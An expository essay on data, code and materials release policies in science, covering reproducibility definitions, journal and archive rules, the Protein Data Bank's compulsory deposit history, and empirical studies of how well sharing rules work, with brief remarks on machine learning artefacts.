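# Rules for releasing data, code and methods in the sciences, and their transfer to machine learning

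## What journals ask scientists to release, and why

Many scientific journals require authors to release the data, computer code and other materials behind a paper so that others can check the work. Some require only a sentence saying whether and where the data are available, while a few rerun the whole analysis before publication. In most fields the rules are recent. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) examined the policies of 62 journals and found that 27% required authors to share data in 2018 and 52% did by the middle of 2025. The share that reran analyses before publication rose from 3% to 19%.

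The usual justification is that authors get credit for publishing and, in exchange, release whatever a skilled reader would need to verify their claims. *Toward Reproducible Computational Research* (Stodden, Guo and Ma, 2013) traces this idea to a 2003 report from the US National Academies. There is also a practical reason for journals to set the requirement. Preparing a dataset for strangers takes an author days or weeks and mostly benefits other people, including rivals, so few authors will do it on their own, but a journal can require it of everyone who wants to publish there.

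### Reproducibility, robustness and replicability

Suppose an economist surveys 2,000 adults and fits a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from others:

log(wage) = a + b × (years of schooling) + c × (age)

The economist reports that b is 0.08, meaning that among people of the same age, wages are about 8% higher for each extra year of schooling.

A second researcher who reruns that regression on the same file is testing *reproducibility*, which is whether the same analysis of the same data gives the same result. The result should be 0.08 again. If it is 0.06, the economist probably left something out of the paper, for instance that the sample excludes part-time workers.

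If the second researcher keeps the file but adds controls for region and parents' education, they are testing *robustness*, which is whether the result holds under other reasonable analyses of the same data. Then b might fall to 0.05 even if nobody made a mistake, because competent people disagree about which controls belong in the formula.

To test *replicability*, the researcher asks 2,000 other adults the same questions and checks whether the new data give a result consistent with the old one. The two results will differ somewhat by chance.

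Published work does worse on some of these tests than on others. SCORE, a programme of 865 researchers funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, applied all three to social and behavioural papers from 2009 to 2018. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 54% of the 143 papers tested for reproducibility gave precisely the same numbers again, and 74% came at least close. Teams tried to replicate 164 papers with new data and succeeded with 49% of them. The new effects were on average less than half the size of the originals.

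Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) tested robustness in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They gave the data behind each of 100 studies to at least five analysts, who chose their own methods. About 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but the analysts unanimously reached it for only 34 of the 100 claims. Studies whose original numbers could not be reproduced had already been dropped, so careless reporting is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. A paper's results can therefore be reproducible and still depend on one debatable choice of method.

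The definitions above agree with the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), but computer scientists have often used the two terms the other way round. *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (Hernández González and Colom, 2023) recounts how the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing, eventually swapped its two definitions to match the other sciences. Some machine learning papers still call rerunning the authors' code "replication".

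### What a checker learns from each artefact

Research artefacts are the data, code, models, materials and protocols behind a paper. Each helps readers check different things, so they may not be able to check much if a journal requires only one.

With the data alone, a checker can count the cases, recompute the averages and try other analyses, but cannot see how the raw file became the numbers in the paper. That process can involve dozens of small decisions about whom to exclude and how to code an ambiguous answer, which the analysis code records. Miske and colleagues found that in SCORE, results were precisely reproduced for 77% of papers with both data and code, roughly 43% of those with data alone, and 11% of those whose dataset analysts had to rebuild from public sources. Part of that gap may arise because researchers who keep shareable code are probably more careful to begin with.

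The argument that code is more than a supplement goes back to Jon Claerbout, a Stanford geophysicist whose group turned seismic recordings into pictures of the rock underground. Each picture was produced by a long chain of programs with many adjustable settings, and even the group's own members could seldom regenerate it from a published description of the chain. In 1992 Claerbout and Martin Karrenbach described electronic documents with a button in every figure caption that recomputed the figure from its data, settings and programs.

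Jonathan Buckheit and David Donoho, also at Stanford, took up the idea in *WaveLab and Reproducible Research* (1995), which accompanied a free software library for wavelets, a tool of signal processing. Their slogan, which summarized Claerbout's view, was that an article about a computation is only an advertisement for the scholarship, which consists of the software and the full set of instructions that produced the figures. The reason is that a reader can check a mathematical proof on the page, but a computation of several thousand lines does not fit in an article, and any step the prose omits may change the answer.

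Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, think machine learning has gone too far in asking for code. Their main example is word2vec, a widely used 2013 method for turning words into lists of numbers. Researchers relied on the released code, and six years passed before anyone publicly documented that it follows a different procedure from the one in the paper. Raff and Farris argue that without the code, other researchers would have had to rebuild the method from the paper, would have failed, and would have forced a correction. They concede that they do not know how to test this counterfactual experimentally. The example also supports releasing code, since a reader could pin down the mismatch only because both the code and the paper were public. But they seem right that running someone's code confirms that it works, not that it does what the article describes.

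Materials and protocols matter most for replication. With the original questionnaire, cell line or test images, another laboratory can repeat the experiment on new subjects, which the original data don't allow. A protocol gives the procedure, and if the authors filed it before the study began, readers can compare it with the paper to see whether the research question changed after the results were known.

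Machine learning adds artefacts of its own. A trained model consists of code and model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run it. With the weights, a checker can repeat the reported tests in hours and devise new ones, but learns little about how the model came to perform as it does. The checker needs the training data to tell whether a high score reflects general skill or test questions that were in that data. Training code shows how the model was trained. Someone with the code, the data and enough computing power can train the model again, although few people outside a handful of companies could pay to do so for the largest models. The second model would not match the first exactly. Raff and Farris cite work in which widely used software libraries gave results that varied by as much as 10% on the same hardware.

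### From a statement to a rerun

Journal requirements vary in strictness. Under the weakest, authors only have to state whether their data and code are available, and the statement need not commit them to much. For example, the *Data and code sharing policy* of ESAIM: M2AN, an applied mathematics journal, includes "available on request from the authors" among its model answers.

Request-based policies are one step stricter. They require authors to supply data or code to readers who ask after publication. Their weakness is that the author decides in private, perhaps years later, whether to answer. The February 2026 version of the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* generally does not allow authors to offer data "upon request" if they must approve the request themselves.

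A deposit requirement makes authors place a copy in a named archive as a condition of publication, rather than leaving them to decide whether to share. A stricter requirement is pre-publication verification, in which the journal or someone acting for it reruns the analysis before the paper appears.

As recently as 2012, few journals required scientists to release data or code. Stodden and colleagues read the policies of 170 journals that June, mainly in statistics, computational biology and general science. Nineteen required data as a condition of publication, and six required code. Another six required code but did not make publication depend on it, and 134 had no policy on code.

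The Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines are the best-known attempt to give journals a common scale. A committee convened by the Center for Open Science, a US non-profit, published them in 2015. They set three levels of strictness for each of eight standards, which include data, code and materials. More than 5,000 journals and organisations signed, but signing committed them only to reviewing their policies against the guidelines. The current version dates from 2025.

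| Requirement | What it involves | TOP 2015 | TOP 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of availability | Authors state whether data or code are available, and where | Level 1 | Disclosed |
| Supply on request | Authors send data or code to readers who ask | No separate level | No separate category |
| Deposit | Authors place data or code in a trusted archive | Level 2 | Shared and Cited |
| Verification before publication | Someone independent reruns the analysis | Level 3 | Computational Reproducibility, a separate practice |

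*TOP 2025* (Grant, Corker and colleagues, 2026) explains why the guidelines dropped numbered levels. Readers assumed that a higher level was better for every journal and every kind of study, and a scoring system based on the levels reinforced that assumption. The new categories for data and code are "Disclosed", "Shared and Cited", and "Certified". "Certified" means that an independent party has confirmed that the authors deposited and documented their files properly. It doesn't require anyone to run the code, and rerunning the analysis now comes under a separate heading. A journal can set different requirements for data and code, such as requiring only a statement about data but a deposit for code.

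The TOP guidelines leave open what a good deposit contains. In December 2022 the data editors of several economics journals, who enforce the journals' data and code policies, issued a more specific set of shared rules, the Data and Code Availability Standard (DCAS). The AEA Data Editor's *Launching DCAS* (2022) says the standard aims to make compliance easier through common requirements. The sixteen rules of *DCAS v1.0* describe a replication package, the archived data, code and instructions that someone needs to reproduce a paper's results.

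Several of the rules seem to have come from past problems. Authors must include the programs that turn raw data into analysis data as well as those that produce the final tables, and state how long the code takes to run. If others must buy the data or apply for access, authors must give the expected cost and delay. A licence must permit people unconnected with the authors to use the files for replication, and the instructions must list anything missing.

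Papers in journals with stricter rules tend to share more data. Miske and colleagues could get the data for 16% of papers in journals without a sharing or checking policy, 66% where the journal required data and code, and all of them where it also checked reproducibility. Among the papers they could test, 65% of those from journals that ran checks reproduced precisely, which was no better than the roughly 70% from journals that only required sharing, but higher than the 40% from journals with no policy. Miske and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory. Most of the strict journals are in economics and political science, which may have different habits for other reasons, so the comparison is weak evidence that the rules themselves cause the differences. It is better evidence that most data are unavailable when journals have no rule.

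### Two kinds of harm

A release can hurt someone, and there are two quite different ways for this to happen.

Releasing data can expose the people or places it describes. Deleting names from a survey often fails to hide anyone, because the only 61-year-old dentist in a small town is easy to find. Publishing the coordinates of a rare orchid helps ecologists but can also help thieves. Workable remedies exist, though they are sometimes expensive. Miske and colleagues mention anonymised files, secure centres where researchers can analyse records without taking them away, and synthetic datasets that give the same statistical results without containing real people's records. The American Economic Association normally still requires authors who cannot publish their data to publish their code and document where the data came from. These authors may also be able to show the data privately to the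 data editor, who can then check the result on everybody's behalf.

A release can also give its readers a capability that some of them will misuse. Examples include a protocol that makes a virus spread more easily, a working attack on a cipher, and the weights of a model that is good at breaking into computers. Removing names does not protect against this, because the people at risk could be anyone, not only those in the data. The danger is in the method, which is usually what a checker most needs to see. The economists' fallback of holding back the data and publishing the code would often release the dangerous part. Controlled access, meaning release only to approved users under conditions, remains possible, but one approved user can permanently undo it by passing on a copy.

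The same file can cause both harms. Model weights may retain passages of private text from the training data and also be useful to an attacker, so an editor who has dealt with the privacy problem still has to consider misuse.

The exceptions in the general standards mostly concern the risk of exposing sensitive data. Grant and colleagues accept data sovereignty (a community's control over data about itself), ethical and human rights issues, legal and proprietary concerns, and lack of resources as grounds for an exception. *DCAS v1.0* allows omissions that rest on legal limits or approved agreements. An editor could stretch "ethical" to cover misuse, but neither document gives a test for when a method is too dangerous to publish or names anyone to apply it. This is not very surprising, because social and behavioural scientists did most of the work on the original TOP guidelines and economists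 wrote DCAS. Researchers in these fields work with a lot of data about people and rarely write code that could be used as a weapon.

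## Protein crystallography: compulsory deposit of structures

Protein crystallographers work out the shapes of proteins by passing X-rays through protein crystals, and nearly all of them now release their measurements along with their results. *Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review* (Joosten, Soueidan and colleagues, 2013) reports that 99.8% of the crystal structures submitted to the field's archive in 2011–2013 came with experimental data. In the 1970s most crystallographers deposited only their results, if they deposited anything, and few journals asked for more.

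### From crystal to model

A crystal scatters an X-ray beam into thousands of spots, and a detector records how bright each spot is. After some corrections, the square root of the brightness gives the structure-factor amplitude, |F|. The list of amplitudes for all the spots is the experimental data, which crystallographers usually call "the structure factors".

Biologists want to know where the atoms are. To find out, the crystallographer first calculates how densely electrons are packed at each point r of the crystal's repeating unit:

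density(r) = (1/V) × Σ |F(h)| × cos(2π h·r − φ(h))

V is the volume of the repeating unit, h is the set of three whole numbers that labels a spot, and the sum runs over all the spots. Each spot contributes a wave. The amplitude |F| is the wave's height, and the phase φ determines where its crests fall. The detector records only brightness, so the crystallographer has to get the phases another way, for example by soaking heavy atoms into the crystal and measuring again, or by taking them from the model of a similar protein. The crystallographer then fits a chain of atoms into the density map and adjusts it until the amplitudes calculated from the model are close to the measured ones. The result is a list of atomic coordinates, the position of each atom in three dimensions.

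Building these models takes a lot of judgement. According to *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* (Terwilliger and Bricogne, 2014), most models contain some features that a thorough inspection would show to be wrong, though the errors are usually small. A group of atoms may point the wrong way, or a drug molecule may sit in the wrong place. If the phases come from the model, the map also tends to show whatever is in the model, even if it isn't in the crystal, a problem called model bias. The errors can be severe at a resolution of about 3.5 ångströms or poorer, because the map is too blurred to separate neighbouring carbon atoms, which are only about 1.5 ångströms apart.

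A reader who has only the coordinates can check the chemistry, such as whether the bonds have sensible lengths and whether any atoms overlap. But a model can pass those tests and still be wrong about the crystal. The standard measure of fit is

R = Σ | |F_obs| − |F_calc| | / Σ |F_obs|

where F_obs is measured and F_calc comes from the model. The reader can calculate F_calc from the coordinates, but F_obs is in the experimental data and nowhere else. Without it, they have to take the authors' word for R, and they cannot redraw the map to see whether there is any density where the paper places a drug. A low R is not conclusive either, because a model with enough adjustable positions can fit noise. Since the early 1990s crystallographers have guarded against this by setting some spots aside during fitting and testing the model on them afterwards, which again requires the amplitudes.

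The coordinates are closer to a result than to data. Baker and Saenger (1999) wrote in *Deposition and release of macromolecular structural data* that true validation is impossible without the structure factors.

### From letters and phone calls to a policy

Before 1971 a few laboratories exchanged coordinates on punched cards. Berman (2008), in *The Protein Data Bank*, recalls that each atom took one card, so sending even a small protein like myoglobin meant posting more than 1,000 cards. Berman was one of several young crystallographers who wanted a central archive. At a symposium in June 1971 Walter Hamilton, a chemist at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, offered to host one, and the Protein Data Bank opened that October with seven structures.

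Deposit was voluntary. People wrote to or telephoned crystallographers who had published new papers and asked for their coordinates, which was feasible because the field was so small that they knew almost everyone in it. By January 1976 the archive held 23 structures. Depositors rarely sent structure factors. Terwilliger and Bricogne explain that crystallographers saw the measurements as a means to an end, and believed they owned a structure and had exclusive rights to interpret it for some time.

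In the 1980s structures became easier to solve and more useful to other biologists, and some crystallographers began to demand compulsory deposit. According to *The data universe of structural biology* (Berman, Vallat and Lawson, 2020), Richard Dickerson wrote to colleagues and journals urging them to make deposit a condition of publication, and Fred Richards of Yale circulated a petition that almost 200 colleagues signed. Meanwhile a committee of the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr) spent several years working out what authors should deposit.

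The result was the IUCr's *Policy on Publication and the Deposition of Data from Crystallographic Studies* (1989), which asked authors to deposit coordinates and structure factors in the Protein Data Bank when they published, and to state in the paper that they had done so. How much to deposit depended on what the paper claimed. If it only traced the path of the protein's chain, the coordinates of one carbon atom per amino acid were enough, but if it discussed individual side chains, the authors had to deposit coordinates for every atom in the model. Papers purely about methods were exempt.

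Authors could also ask for a hold period, a fixed delay between deposit and public release, of up to one year after publication for coordinates and four years for structure factors. The IUCr reasoned that early results would be inaccurate in detail and that investigators should have the chance to finish interpreting their data. But it also thought that indefinite protection would harm science and risk losing the data permanently.

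The IUCr could only urge other journals to follow its policy, but funders helped. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences made its grants conditional on sharing structures, and in 1992 its parent, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), adopted the IUCr policy. Journals followed over several years. *Nature* adopted the guideline for coordinates in January 1996, but its editors kept discretion over when to apply it, according to the IUCr's notice *Coordinating Nature*.

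Enforcement was patchy. Alexander Wlodawer, a crystallographer at the US National Cancer Institute, looked for papers without deposited coordinates and found some in *Cell*, *Nature*, *Nature Structural Biology* and *Biochemistry*. In *Making protein structure coordinates available*, Wlodawer reported that the editors of *Cell* and *Nature* never answered letters about the missing coordinates. The editors of the other two journals replied, and the authors deposited their coordinates.

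The rule on structure factors was weaker still. Under the 1989 text, authors "should" deposit them. Baker, Blundell and colleagues (1996), several of whom were IUCr officers, described this in *Deposition of macromolecular data* as "recommended but not insisted on". They wanted deposit to be required, partly so that referees could catch wrong structures and partly because colleagues at a recent meeting had reported losing data. A few years later, the archive's staff noticed that one of the most common uses of the stored structure factors was to replace copies that crystallographers had misplaced.

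### The dispute over holds

By 1998 the argument was about when coordinates should be released. In a letter to *Science*, *Immediate Release of Crystallographic Data*, Wlodawer, Davies and colleagues (1998), including Joel Sussman, who ran the archive, called for an end to holds on coordinates once a paper was out. They accepted that the one-year hold had been reasonable in 1989, when a structure rarely took less than a year to solve and often took several. Since then, better equipment and software had often cut that time to less than the hold. A rival could, for example, solve a structure again from scratch in eight months while the first group's coordinates stayed locked for twelve, which would waste the rival's time without protecting anyone. The letter added that gene sequencing had never allowed long holds, and that modellers and drug designers could do little with a structure they could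 not download.

*Science* itself required deposit but allowed a hold. Its editor, Floyd Bloom, explained in a note above the letter that the delay gave people who had taken on expensive and risky projects time to benefit from them. Baker and Saenger added that some protein structures still took many years to solve, and that without the option of a hold, companies might stop publishing or turn to journals with no deposit rule. They thought a complete archive with some entries briefly locked was arguably worth more than an incomplete one. They also had to consider their members' views. In a poll by *Nature Structural Biology*, 33% opposed ending holds on coordinates, and the IUCr's consultations suggested that crystallographers were about evenly split.

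The reply about speed is convincing for a typical protein and much less so for the hardest ones, since a fall in the usual time doesn't help a group that spent six years on one structure. But even that group gets credit for the structure when it publishes. The hold adds a head start on the follow-up papers, and it is hard to see why that should outweigh other people's ability to check the first paper. Wlodawer's most awkward example for defenders of holds was lysozyme, an enzyme crystallographers had studied for decades. The archive had 19 sets of lysozyme coordinates on hold at the time. The commercial argument was stronger, and Wlodawer conceded that it might be valid for research that companies paid for.

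In July 1998 the Protein Data Bank introduced new release options and *Science* changed its policy. Sussman (1998), in *Protein Data Bank Deposits*, counted 931 new entries over the following months. Depositors sent 813 of them through the latest deposit software and asked to delay the release of fewer than 22% of those. The Protein Data Bank (1999) newsletter put the share at about 20%, down from well over 75% a year earlier.

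That comparison probably exaggerates the change. The new software let authors choose "release on publication", so anyone who only wanted to keep a structure private until the paper appeared no longer had to ask for a hold. A more relevant baseline comes from Wlodawer's *Open letter* (1998) to the IUCr, which reports that 45% of new structures were unavailable when the papers describing them came out. A drop from 45% to about 20% would still be large for one year, and the new menu option seems to have caused much of it.

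NIH (1999) ended the one-year hold on coordinates for its grantees, giving the same reason as Wlodawer's group, that most structures now took far less time. In 2000 the IUCr's *Guidelines for the deposition and release of macromolecular coordinate and experimental data* made structure factors compulsory alongside coordinates and cut the maximum hold to six months for both. Baker and Saenger had suggested a year for structure factors. Under the guidelines, journals were also to withhold final acceptance of a paper until its authors had supplied the archive's entry codes.

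The archive took the last step itself. From 1 February 2008, as wwPDB's *2007 News* (2007) announced, it would no longer take the coordinates of a crystal structure without the structure factors. (The wwPDB is the partnership of American, European and Japanese centres that has run the archive since 2003.)

| Year | Who set the rule | Atomic coordinates | Structure factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Protein Data Bank | Voluntary | Voluntary |
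| 1989 | IUCr | Deposit at publication, hold of up to 1 year | Deposit recommended, hold of up to 4 years |
| 1999 | NIH, for its grantees | Release at publication | No change |
| 2000 | IUCr | Deposit before acceptance, hold of up to 6 months | Same as coordinates |
| 2008 | Protein Data Bank | Required | Required |

The totals show no sign of the exodus that Baker and Saenger feared. The archive had 9,179 sets of coordinates in January 1999 and reached 100,000 entries in 2014. Its 1999 newsletter reported that companies had begun to deposit structures they had not published. These figures don't show how many structures companies solved and kept to themselves, so the worry about industry remains partly untested.

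### Why almost everyone complied

Compulsory deposit worked largely because of the entry code. When an author deposits a structure, the archive issues a short code that identifies it, and an editor can ask for the code before accepting the paper. Checking it takes a minute and requires no knowledge of crystallography. A policy of sharing data on request gives an editor nothing to check before acceptance. The code was useful because there was a single archive. The 1989 policy named it, so journals didn't have to decide which repositories were good enough, and readers knew where to look.

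Standard formats made deposit easier. The archive had used a common format for coordinates since the 1970s, which hundreds of programs could read, but each laboratory labelled the columns in its structure-factor files in its own way. In the mid-1990s the archive and the IUCr agreed on a standard format for structure factors, and the archive converted nearly all its old files. It also let authors upload files over the web. The share of new X-ray entries that came with structure factors rose from 25% to more than 50% in four years, and the archive's staff thought easier uploading was probably part of the reason.

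Having everyone use the same format seems to have mattered more than having a well-designed one. The old coordinate format kept the 80-column lines of punched cards, and the largest structures had to be split across several files. A better format was ready by 1996, but depositors and programmers resisted it. The developers of crystallographic software agreed to adopt it only in 2011, three years after deposit of the experimental data became compulsory.

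Peer pressure also helped. The crystallographers who signed Richards's petition were asking for a rule that would bind themselves, so their demand was harder to dismiss as coming from outsiders who wanted free data. Depositors also benefited through better software. Terwilliger and Bricogne describe how programmers had once tested new methods on a handful of datasets from their own laboratories. With the archive they could use thousands, and the improved software then helped crystallographers solve their next structures. Much later, Google DeepMind also used the archive's coordinates to train AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures.

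In 1989 the reformers also compromised on timing, asking reluctant colleagues to deposit their files but letting them delay the release. Once nearly everyone was depositing, shortening the delay was a much smaller request. Baker and Saenger credited the 1989 guidelines with the change from few journals requiring any deposit to almost all requiring at least coordinates. But in November 1998 the archive was still holding back about 1,300 files of structure factors, compared with about 2,000 it had released, so outsiders could not yet use roughly two in five of them to check a model.

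All these things happened together, and nobody can say how much each contributed. The history of structure factors comes closest to a test. While journals mostly just recommended depositing them, about half of new entries included them. At the end of 2007, RCSB PDB (2007), the American partner in the archive, counted 30,057 structure-factor files for 40,855 X-ray entries, or 74%, but this total includes many old entries from the voluntary years. Persuasion and convenience had already led many researchers to deposit structure factors, but the share of new entries with them reached almost 100% only once the archive refused coordinates submitted without them.

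Crystallography was also an easy case in some respects, because the files were small by 1990s standards, varied little between laboratories, and contained no information about living people.

### What reviewers get to see

Compulsory deposit of structure factors lets the archive routinely test models against measurements, which soon became urgent. Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues (2014) recount in *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource* that twelve published structures were alleged in 2008 to rest on fabricated data. Partly in response, the archive convened a task force of crystallographers, who ran many checks on all of its roughly 70,000 entries. Their methods could identify the suspect structures.

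The lasting result was the validation report, which the archive now produces for each new structure. It scores how well the model fits the measurements and how plausible its geometry is, and ranks those scores against the whole archive and against structures of similar resolution. A reviewer who has never solved a structure can quickly see whether one is among the worst few per cent.

However, reviewers need the report while they are reviewing, and many did not have it. Joosten and colleagues compared the date of each deposit with the dates on which journals received and accepted the paper. Only 3.4% of papers in 2012 had structures that arrived after acceptance. But they could trace a submission date for about half of the 2012 structures, and authors had deposited roughly a third of those after submitting the paper. A quarter of the deposits between submission and acceptance came in the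 last six days. Joosten and colleagues suspect that editors were delaying formal acceptance until the code arrived, which would have enforced the rule but too late to help the reviewers.

Prestigious journals did worse. Over 2000–2012, 69% of the traceable papers in *Nature* and 66% in *Cell* had late deposits in this sense, compared with 5% in *Proteins*, which plainly instructed authors to deposit when they submitted the manuscript. Researchers probably delayed for fear of rivals, because a new entry's title and protein sequence can reveal what a group has just solved. The archive already let depositors hide the sequence until release, and they did so for about two thirds of the entries awaiting release.

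The archive's leaders agreed with the criticism. In a *Comment* (2013) by Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues, they promised an option to hide titles as well, from early 2014. In 2010 they had asked the main journals in writing to require validation reports with each submission. *Acta Crystallographica Section D* began requiring them that year, and the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, which published more papers on such structures than any other journal, followed in 2012.

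A report is only a summary, so it may show that a model is good overall but not whether the density supports the particular claim a reviewer wants to check, such as that a drug binds in a certain pocket. In *Submission of structural biology data for review purposes* (2021), Baker, Bond and colleagues argued that the archive cannot judge whether a paper's conclusions follow from its data, and that this is the reviewers' job. Editors of the IUCr's journals could already ask authors for the coordinates and processed measurements, but asking caused delays, which made weak interpretations more likely to go unnoticed. Since the start of 2022, three of those journals have required authors to upload these files for reviewers.

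Preprints, manuscripts that authors post publicly before peer review, have reopened the question of when structures should be released. The rules tied release to journal publication, so a group could announce a structure in a preprint months before anyone else could examine it. In December 2020 ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes preprints, invited structural biologists to pledge to release their files at the same time as the preprint. At the time, it knew of no preprint server that checked whether files had been released. *wwPDB Data Release Policy on Public Preprint Archives* (Persikova, 2024) restates the archive's own policy, which is to treat a preprint that cites an entry code as a publication and release the structure. Authors who leave out the code may therefore be able to keep the structure on hold, for up to a year if no publication appears.

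During the pandemic, some groups released coronavirus structures as soon as they had them, before writing any paper. *Improving SARS-CoV-2 structures* reports that other crystallographers examined these models more strictly than ordinary peer review would have, and that their corrections also improved later structures. The paper argues against making a habit of releasing preliminary models, on the grounds that depositors should normally check their own work first and that an ordinary structure probably wouldn't attract many volunteers to correct it.

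## Science magazine: data and code on request

By 2011, authors who published a protein structure in *Science* had been depositing it in the Protein Data Bank for years, and an editor could confirm the deposit from the entry code. Most other fields had no single archive that everyone used. *Science* publishes papers in nearly all of them, and it was hard to work out what each should deposit. In February 2011 the journal avoided this problem with a rule that made authors responsible for supplying their own data and code. A decade later Yeston, one of its editors, wrote in *All's FAIR in love and publishing* that working out what each field should deposit was still the journal's biggest remaining challenge on data.

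The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, quoted *Science*'s policy a few years later. Authors had to make available to any reader all data needed to "understand, assess, and extend the conclusions of the manuscript", along with all computer code involved in creating or analysing the data. Large datasets belonged in an approved archive if there was one, and otherwise in the journal's supplementary materials or, as a last resort, on an archived institutional website. Authors could keep everything else on their own computers as long as they sent it to people who asked. If the code for a simulation wasn't in the supplement, someone who wanted to check it would have to email the author and wait for a reply.

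### Emails to 180 authors

Victoria Stodden, who had earlier surveyed journals' policies, tested the rule with Seiler and Ma in *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility* (2018). They drew a random sample of 204 computational papers that *Science* had published under the rule. Only 24, about 12%, came with data and code that a reader could get without asking.

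In the spring of 2013 a student at Columbia University emailed authors to request the files for the other 180 papers. About 26% never replied, and 36% sent data and code. According to Zimmer's *How to Fix Science's Code Problem*, some authors flatly refused to give their code to a stranger. Miłkowski, Hensel and Hohol's *Replicability or reproducibility?* (2018) mentions others who asked why the student wanted the files, promised to send them and didn't, or pointed back to the supplementary material. The rule entitled any reader to the files, whatever their reasons, though an author may reasonably want to know whether a stranger is a rival.

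Counting the 24 papers that needed no email, Stodden, Seiler and Ma obtained files for 89 of the 204, or 44%. Rerunning all 89 would have taken a great deal of work, so they estimated how many would reproduce. They first judged from the files that 56 papers were potentially reproducible. Then they picked 22 of those at random, tried to reproduce them and succeeded with 21. Applying that success rate to all 56 gives

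56 × (21/22) ÷ 204 ≈ 0.26

or 26% of the original sample. This doesn't mean that the other 74% were wrong. For 115 papers the team had no files to run, and for another 33 the files looked inadequate. By the same arithmetic only two or three papers would have failed in the rerun itself. The figure mostly measures how often a determined reader could check a paper at all.

The student was asking as part of a survey, and a colleague with a specific scientific question might have got more replies. A reader who suspected a mistake might have got fewer. The papers were also recent, none much more than two years old, which probably helped. Minocher, Atmaca and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the reproducibility of social learning research published between 1955 and 2018*, looked for the data behind 560 papers on how people and animals learn from each other. They searched online and wrote to authors,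 and recovered data for 30%. The chance of success halved with every six years since publication:

chance after t years = chance at publication × (1/2)^(t/6)

If *Science* papers followed the same curve, a 44% chance would fall to 22% after six years and 11% after twelve. Some of that decline must reflect older habits rather than lost files, because scientists in the 1970s were less likely to expect requests. But authors also change jobs and hard drives fail, and a rule that relies on the author's own copy doesn't protect against either.

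Biomedical authors did far worse at keeping their promises. Livia Puljak of the Catholic University of Croatia and colleagues examined 3,556 articles that 282 BMC journals published in one month (Library Learning Space, 2022). In 381 articles, the authors linked to data in an online repository. In another 1,792, they said they would supply their data on reasonable request. Puljak's team asked for the data and did not receive it for 1,669 of those 1,792 articles (93%).

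This is much worse than the result at *Science*, but the two groups of authors are not quite comparable. Puljak's figure leaves out the 381 articles whose authors had already posted their data, and those authors were probably the most willing to share. Even if all 381 links worked, only about 500 of the 2,173 articles whose authors posted data or offered it on request would have yielded any, and three quarters of those would be articles with data already posted.

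### Compulsory deposit at *Cognition*

The psychology journal *Cognition* adopted a stricter rule. Authors submitting papers from 1 March 2015 had to make their data public before publication, in the journal's supplementary files or an outside repository. *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility* (Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues, 2018) examined 591 articles from before and after the change. The share with a statement that data were available rose from 25% to 78%.

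Many of those statements did not lead to usable data. Hardwicke's team opened the files and checked whether the data were complete and whether a stranger could understand them. The share of all articles with data that passed rose from 6% to 49%, so about half the papers submitted under a compulsory rule still lacked usable data. Compliance was still improving when the study ended. By then, nearly every new article had a statement and about three quarters of the datasets looked usable.

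Psychologists were already starting to share more before 2015, so a simple comparison of before and after would give the rule credit for some of that. To separate the two, the team fitted this model:

logit(p) = β0 + β1 × time + β2 × post + β3 × (time × post)

Here p is the probability that an article has a statement that its data are available, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). Time runs in steps of 50 days, and "post" is 0 for articles submitted before the rule and 1 for those submitted after it. So β1 captures the existing trend, β2 a sudden jump when the rule began, and β3 any change in the trend afterwards. Before the rule, the probability was growing by about 4% every 50 days. It then jumped by an estimated 53%, and grew faster from there. (These are relative changes, so a jump of 53% would take a probability of 0.40 to about 0.61.)

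The jump is better evidence that a rule changed behaviour than anything in the *Science* study. It isn't conclusive, because a new editor-in-chief arrived at the same time and may have pressed authors in other ways. The journal had also posted the announcement online in November 2014, so authors who disliked the rule had a few months to submit early and avoid it. That would make the articles before and after the date less alike.

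The team then tried to reproduce 35 of the articles with usable data, checking 1,324 numbers. An article passed only if every number they checked came within 10% of the published one. Eleven passed without help, and another eleven passed after the authors explained something or supplied what was missing. The remaining thirteen each had at least one number the team could not reproduce. Only 64 of the 1,324 numbers were still wrong, and the team found no clear sign that the errors seriously affected any paper's conclusions.

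Much the same happened at *Psychological Science*, which gave authors a badge for posting data instead of requiring it. In *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* (2021), Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues took 25 papers whose data had already passed a check for usability. They reproduced the results of nine unaided and six more with the authors' help. A typical check took about seven hours. The most common problem was that the article didn't fully describe the analysis. For instance, it might not name the statistical test or mention that the authors had excluded some participants. Analysis scripts would normally record such choices, but only six of the 25 papers came with them. So even with the data in a public archive, the checkers often ended up emailing the authors, as the student at Columbia had.

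### Six hundred papers from 62 journals

The largest study of this kind is the reproducibility part of SCORE, the DARPA programme. Miske and colleagues looked for the data behind a random sample of 600 papers from 2009 to 2018, balanced across fields and years. They counted data as available if the authors had posted them or sent them on request, and by that generous standard they got data for 144 papers (24%). About 20% of the 600 came with both data and code. For another 38 papers, the team could rebuild the dataset from original sources, such as census files.

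They counted a result as approximately reproduced if effects came within 15% of the original and p-values (a measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect) within 0.05. Like the rate of precise matches, the approximate rate depended heavily on what the analysts had to work with:

| What the analysts had | At least approximately reproduced | Precisely reproduced |
|---|---|---|
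| Authors' data and code | 91% | 77% |
| Authors' data only | about 73% | about 43% |
| Neither, so they rebuilt the dataset from its sources | about 38% | about 11% |

Without the code, an analyst who has the data and a decent description can usually get close to the published answer, but often can't match it exactly. Even getting close is unlikely without the authors' dataset. Only about 22 papers fall in the middle row, though, so its true rates could easily be 15 or 20 percentage points higher or lower.

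Data availability also varied widely between fields. The team got data for more than half of the political science papers and about two fifths of those in economics, but for only about one in seven of those in the other fields together and about 3% of those in education.

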